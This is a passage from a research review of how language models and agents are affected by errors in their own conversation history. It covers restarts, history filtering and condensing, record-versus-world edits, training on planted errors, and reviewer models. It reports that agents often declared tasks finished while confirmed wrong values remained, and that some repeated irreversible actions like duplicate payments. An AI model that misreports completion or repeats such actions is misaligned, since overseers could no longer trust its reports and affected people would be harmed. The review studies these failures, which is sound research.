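| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

SNOWBALL recovered 18% of GPT-4o's loss and 31% of GPT-4o-mini's, but it made messages longer and longer. RECAP recovered about half, but it requires knowing which message will be the last, which nobody knows in advance in real use.

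Scores are 14 to 18 points lower in RECAP than in the single-message test, even though RECAP's last message contains the same list and the model has had an extra try and evidence that its earlier answers were wrong. The main difference is the conversation before the list, much of which consists of the model's own failed attempts. RECAP can't separate the effect of those attempts from that of the user's scattered messages, but it does suggest that repeating the facts in the same conversation works less well than repeating them in a new one.

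Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to start over by asking the model to consolidate everything the user has told it so far, then pasting the result into a new conversation. They didn't test this exact procedure. Their evidence is the high score for the single list, but the researchers had checked the pieces in that list. A model that has assumed a bank fee may well include the fee in its consolidated request. The mediator tested by Liu and colleagues, which writes a similar request automatically, recovered a little over half of the loss.

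Starting over also requires the user to notice that something is wrong, and it discards any good work in the old conversation. When Li and colleagues replaced models' earlier replies with placeholders, about one success in seven became a failure.

ERGO, a 2025 method by Haziq Mohammad Khalid and others, automates the restart. When it detects that a conversation is deteriorating, it combines the user's earlier messages into one prompt and leaves out the model's replies. Huang and colleagues report that this did better than keeping the full history on math and coding, but only in synthetic conversations. Lin and colleagues tested a lighter version, a prompting method called "reset-then-answer", on Qwen3-8B. It raised accuracy on math problems split across messages from 65.9% to 72.8%, closing about a third of the gap to the 87.4% the model scored when it received all the pieces in one list.

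### Shortening and filtering the history

A sliding window keeps only the most recent turns in the context. Sinha and colleagues found that the smaller the window, the longer Gemma3-12B stayed accurate in the running sum. A smaller window contains fewer old mistakes, but it also shortens the context, so some of the gain could come from less long-context degradation.

The running sum suits this remedy unusually well because the model needs only the dictionary, the last total and the new word. Sinha and colleagues point out that a fixed window works only for tasks like this, where the next step doesn't depend on the distant past. In the bookkeeping example, a user might say early on that bank fees don't count. Once that message leaves the window, the model may start adding fees again. A window can't fix an inherited error either, because the latest total stays in the context whether it is right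 or wrong.

Huang and colleagues built a more selective filter, which decides on each turn whether GPT-5.2 should see its earlier replies. They trained a small classifier to predict whether a judge would prefer the answer written with those replies in view. It uses the turn number, the length of the history, the type of request, and numerical summaries of the text. The filter keeps the replies if

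P(full history gives the better answer) − λ × (relative length of the history) ≥ τ

where λ sets how much weight to give to cost and τ is the threshold. With well-chosen values, the filter kept over 99% of the performance of the full history while using 87% of the tokens. This is a modest saving in cost and doesn't show any gain in reliability. The filter also carried over well to the other models in the study, so the decision may depend more on the conversation than on the model.

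Other methods rewrite the history instead of dropping parts of it. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *MT-OSC*, condense four turns at a time into a single exchange. A model does this in the background, so the user doesn't have to wait. It works from hand-written examples of what to keep word for word, what to merge and what to leave out. A simple rule prevents condensing when the user has supplied a lot of text and the model's replies keep referring to the same things, since a summary might lose something important. These are some of the results:

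| Task | Score with full history | Score with condensed history | History tokens, full → condensed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 81.1% | 86.8% | 165 → 124 |
| Math | 83.5% | 84.8% | 1,260 → 354 |
| Python functions | 74.7% | 77.3% | 539 → 272 |
| Database queries | 77.0% | 79.4% | 105 → 104 |
| Recalling earlier turns | 94.2% | 92.2% | 1,258 → 562 |

Across all ten test sets, Singh and colleagues found no statistically significant change in performance (p = 0.118). On the database set, the score rose by more than two points although the history hardly changed, so the rise was probably chance, and small gains here deserve little trust. On one set of open-ended conversations, condensing lowered the rating from 8.6 to 7.9 out of 10. The method clearly saves tokens, but the evidence that it makes models more reliable is weak.

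Singh and colleagues also tried dropping the oldest messages first, which amounts to a sliding window. They left out the results because this method did so much worse than keeping every message. Their conversations seem to depend on early messages far more than the running-sum task does.

### When the error is also in the world

In a chat, a wrong total of 47 exists only as text, so a developer can remove the mistake completely by changing it to 45. But if an agent has already frozen a supplier's account because of the 47, deleting the message about the freeze does not unfreeze the account, which takes another action. The deletion also removes the agent's evidence that the account is frozen.

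Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. In their terms, the record is everything the agent reads about its task, including its past actions, its reasoning and the receipts that software returned for each action. The world is what those actions changed, such as files and database rows. The researchers froze agents partway through a task, edited either the record or the world, and had a model continue from there. They could restore the same moment repeatedly, so only the edit differed between runs.

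In Pakhomov and colleagues' first experiment, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan with a meal or a venue in each square. It uses tools to find the right value for each square and then commits it. The researchers took 319 moments when an agent had already committed a wrong value, left the grid unchanged and tried four versions of the record. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued the task for up to 24 steps. Recovery is the share of the next few unfinished squares that end up correct, and a wrongly filled square counts as unfinished.

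| What the record contained | Recovery |
|---|---|
| The original history, error included | 50.1% |
| The original history and a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| The original history and a true note giving the error and the correct value | 65.8% |
| A false history in which the agent had committed the correct value | 43.7% |

The true note and the false history both contain the correct value, but the note helped and the false history did harm. If models simply copied values they could see, the false history should have done better than the original. A plausible partial explanation is that the model treats the square as finished and doesn't return to it. This can't explain all of the harm, because the false history lowered recovery more through the other squares (4.1 points) than through the one it described (2.3 points). Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for this.

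The note mainly helped with the square it named, which accounted for 11.6 of the 15.2 points gained over the empty note. The benefit also depended on including the correct value. In a further test, a note with only the correct value raised recovery by 11.7 points over the original history, while a note that identified the error without correcting it had no clear effect. A system that manages an agent's history will often detect that something failed without having the correct value.

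The two edits differ in source as well as truth, since the note came in a user message and the false history put the value in the agent's own action. This may matter because Tsui found that non-thinking models correct mistakes more readily when a user appears to have made them. To separate the effects of source and truth, Pakhomov and colleagues propose adding a false note from the user and a truthful correction in the agent's own history. The 24-step limit is a smaller concern because, although most runs used all their steps, the gap between the two edits had already appeared after six.

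Mismatches of this kind also occur when no experimenter introduces them. Agents declared the task finished 1,074 times in the original runs from which the researchers took their 319 moments. In 393 of those cases, the grid still contained a wrong value that a receipt had confirmed as set.

### The same receipt in two worlds

The second experiment changed the world as well as the record. It used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps in which an agent writes Python code to carry out a user's request. Pakhomov and colleagues stopped the agent just after it had first changed some data, for example by sending an email. They kept the success receipt or replaced it with an error message stating that nothing had changed. Independently, they left the change in place or restored the database to its earlier state. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued on 65 kinds of task, and completed the whole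 task this often:

| State of the world | Success receipt | Failure receipt |
|---|---|---|
| The change is missing | 28.5% | 45.4% |
| The change is present | 48.8% | 38.5% |

A success receipt therefore led to a 17-point drop when it was false and a 10-point gain when it was true. The researchers repeated the test with six more models. In six of the eight overall, the receipt's effect clearly depended on whether it was true.

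The models did not rely on the receipt alone. When it falsely reported success, they repeated the original request about half the time, compared with 10% when the change had really been made. In tasks where the action had added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false failure receipt, compared with 4% after a true success receipt, an error that would pay a supplier twice if the row were a payment.

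Here too, the receipts differed in more than whether they were true. Only the error message explicitly stated that no data had changed, which may have made the models more likely to try again. Pakhomov and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the test with receipts that match in content.

### Clean histories or visible failures?

Replacing wrong replies with correct ones made models more accurate in the earlier experiments, where the error existed only in the text. In the new experiments, the edit made the record look correct but left the error in place, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict.

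Pakhomov and colleagues don't test simple deletion, since every version of the record still contained some account of the action. But they describe a study by Gumaan of very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When Gumaan deleted a failed step and let the model retry from a clean context, the model repeated the failed call more than under any other condition and didn't complete more tasks. The study also gives some support for hiding failures, because a model was more likely to choose the failed call as its next action when the history contained that call and its error.

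So neither policy works in every case. When the failure was left visible, 50% of the squares were right, compared with 44% when a false success covered it. The most successful version left the error visible and added a true correction. For the supplier, this would mean recording that the agent froze the account by mistake, that the account is still frozen, and that the correct total is 45. If an agent's tools allow it, developers can also restore both the record and whatever the agent changed to their state before the error. This works for a file or a database, but not for an email that someone has already read.

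### Training on bad histories

Training is meant to make a model cope with a faulty history on its own. It requires access to the model's weights, but afterwards it adds nothing to the cost of each conversation.

Nam and colleagues planted wrong answers in the training problems, either as the model's earlier replies or as the user's suggestions, and used reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers. They also trained the same models without planted errors for comparison. The models trained on planted errors scored 43% higher than the comparison models on tests with wrong answers in their histories, and 60% higher on tests with wrong suggestions from the user. These are relative gains, averaged over three models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six multiple-choice tests, some of which the models hadn't trained on.

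The benefit varied by subject. With three planted replies, Qwen3-4B's average rose from 47% to 65% on tests of social reasoning but stayed at about 58% on science and general knowledge. Some gains are also inflated because they are measured against ordinary training, which made Qwen2.5-3B far more vulnerable to wrong suggestions from the user. Its accuracy on school science questions was 72% before training, 14% after ordinary training and 92% after training with planted errors.

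If earlier answers in training are always wrong, a model may also learn the shortcut of avoiding whatever it said before. On GPQA Diamond, Gemma-2-2B scored 34% after training with planted errors, about what it would get by ruling out the planted answer and guessing among the other three. A model that had learned this shortcut would do badly when its earlier answer was right, so a fair test should also include correct answers in the history.

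Nam and colleagues also warn that the gains may not carry over to conversations in which a model makes several attempts of its own. Learning to ignore a bad answer restores the ability the model already had, so it doesn't help with problems the model couldn't solve even without the bad answer.

### Learning from the complete request

Lin and colleagues instead train a model to answer a split request as it would answer the complete one. They call this canonical-context on-policy distillation. Distillation means training one model to match the output of another, and here both are copies of the same model. The first copy, the student, goes through a split conversation, including its own early guesses, and writes a final answer. The second copy, the teacher, never changes and reads only the complete instruction. At each token of the student's answer, the teacher gives its own probabilities for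 what should come next. Training then reduces

the average over answer tokens of D(student's next-token probabilities ‖ teacher's next-token probabilities)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The student practices on answers it really writes, so it can learn to get back on course after a bad start. Training covers only the final answer, because the teacher knows facts that the user hasn't yet revealed in the earlier turns.

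Training on about 6,000 math conversations raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on split math problems from 65.9% to 82.5%, compared with 72.8% using the reset prompt. Accuracy with the full instruction stayed at 90.2%. The same training made the model resist planted solutions in the earlier experiment.

The training also helped with tasks it didn't include, raising the average score for Python, tool calls and database queries from 48.8 to 68.0. Most of that gain doesn't depend on the new method, because ordinary training on correct answers to the same conversations reached 64.5. Ordinary training didn't help with split math problems, so the teacher's advantage is clearest there. But the math gain varied by model, with Qwen3-4B gaining only 1.7 points and Llama-3.1-8B gaining 7.

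Training on the final answer doesn't teach a model to ask questions or hold back an early guess. It also can't correct mistakes that the teacher would make even with the complete instruction. A model that learns to disregard its earlier replies might also ignore useful work in them. Lin and colleagues found no loss of accuracy in one narrow test that required something from an earlier reply.

### Splitting a task into separate steps

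If old output causes problems, a developer could give the model a fresh context for every step. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested this on two puzzles. In the harder one, Checkers Jumping, two rows of n pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 when n is 13. The researchers supplied the winning strategy, so the models only had to carry it out. When the task was split as finely as possible, each request contained the rules and the current position, and the model made one move.

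This usually worked better than generating all the moves at once or restarting every so often. But a model given only the current position can't detect that the last move was wrong, so one mistake ruins the run. The mistakes clustered on a few hard moves. On puzzles with at least 12 pieces a side, OpenAI's o4-mini got some moves wrong more than half the time but made almost no errors on most others.

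Voting can't correct a step that the model usually gets wrong in the same way. If a model makes the same wrong move 60% of the time, a majority of three votes is wrong 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 is wrong 98% of the time. GPT-5.2 with voting solved every puzzle with 14 pieces a side, none with 15, and 96% with 16. A few hard positions that appear only in certain puzzles could produce that pattern, but length alone would not.

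LEAD gives the model a little more context when it seems unsure. The model predicts the next move several times from the current position. If the predictions all agree, LEAD accepts the move. Otherwise, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it, which gives it a chance to notice that a move leads to trouble. LEAD then counts votes for the disputed move until one prediction leads by three. With 13 pieces a side, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles this way and none with ordinary voting.

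A recent history can help as well as harm. Pushkin and Abbé found that when GPT-5.2 got the first of its eight moves right, it usually got the rest right too. LEAD still accepts a move that the model gets wrong every time, because the agreement is unanimous. It also catches errors only before the model commits to a move, and once a wrong move is part of the history, later predictions have to be consistent with it.

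### Review before a serious step

A second model, or a fresh copy of the same model, could review an agent's decision before the agent takes a serious action such as freezing an account or sending a payment. None of the experiments described here had a reviewer approve or block such an action beforehand, so the evidence for this remedy comes mainly from related results.

The puzzle results give some reason to try a different model. Pushkin and Abbé compared four models on puzzles with 13 pieces a side and found that they mostly failed on different moves, so a second model would often get right what the first gets wrong. They suggest combining models but didn't test it. The results give less reason to rely on a fresh copy of the same model, since o4-mini kept making the same mistakes even with a fresh context for every move.

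A second model can also be misled by the first one's record. In nearly all the runs by Pakhomov and colleagues, a different model took over the task, and it still did worse when the record contained a false success. These models had to finish the task, and a reviewer told to look for errors might be more suspicious. Discussion between models may not help either. Barkett and colleagues reported more commitment to a failing choice when two copies of o4-mini discussed an investment, although their figures are inconsistent.

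The information the reviewer receives probably matters at least as much as the choice of model. A reviewer that receives only the agent's note of 47 has nothing to check it against, so it also needs the original instruction and the three payments. It needs access to the account's current state so that it doesn't freeze the account twice.

Researchers could test all this by freezing and restoring agents. They could stop an agent just before an action that can't be undone, then compare no review, review by a fresh copy of the agent and review by a different model, each with and without access to the world. They would also need to count the correct actions that a reviewer blocks, because a reviewer could prevent every mistake by rejecting everything.
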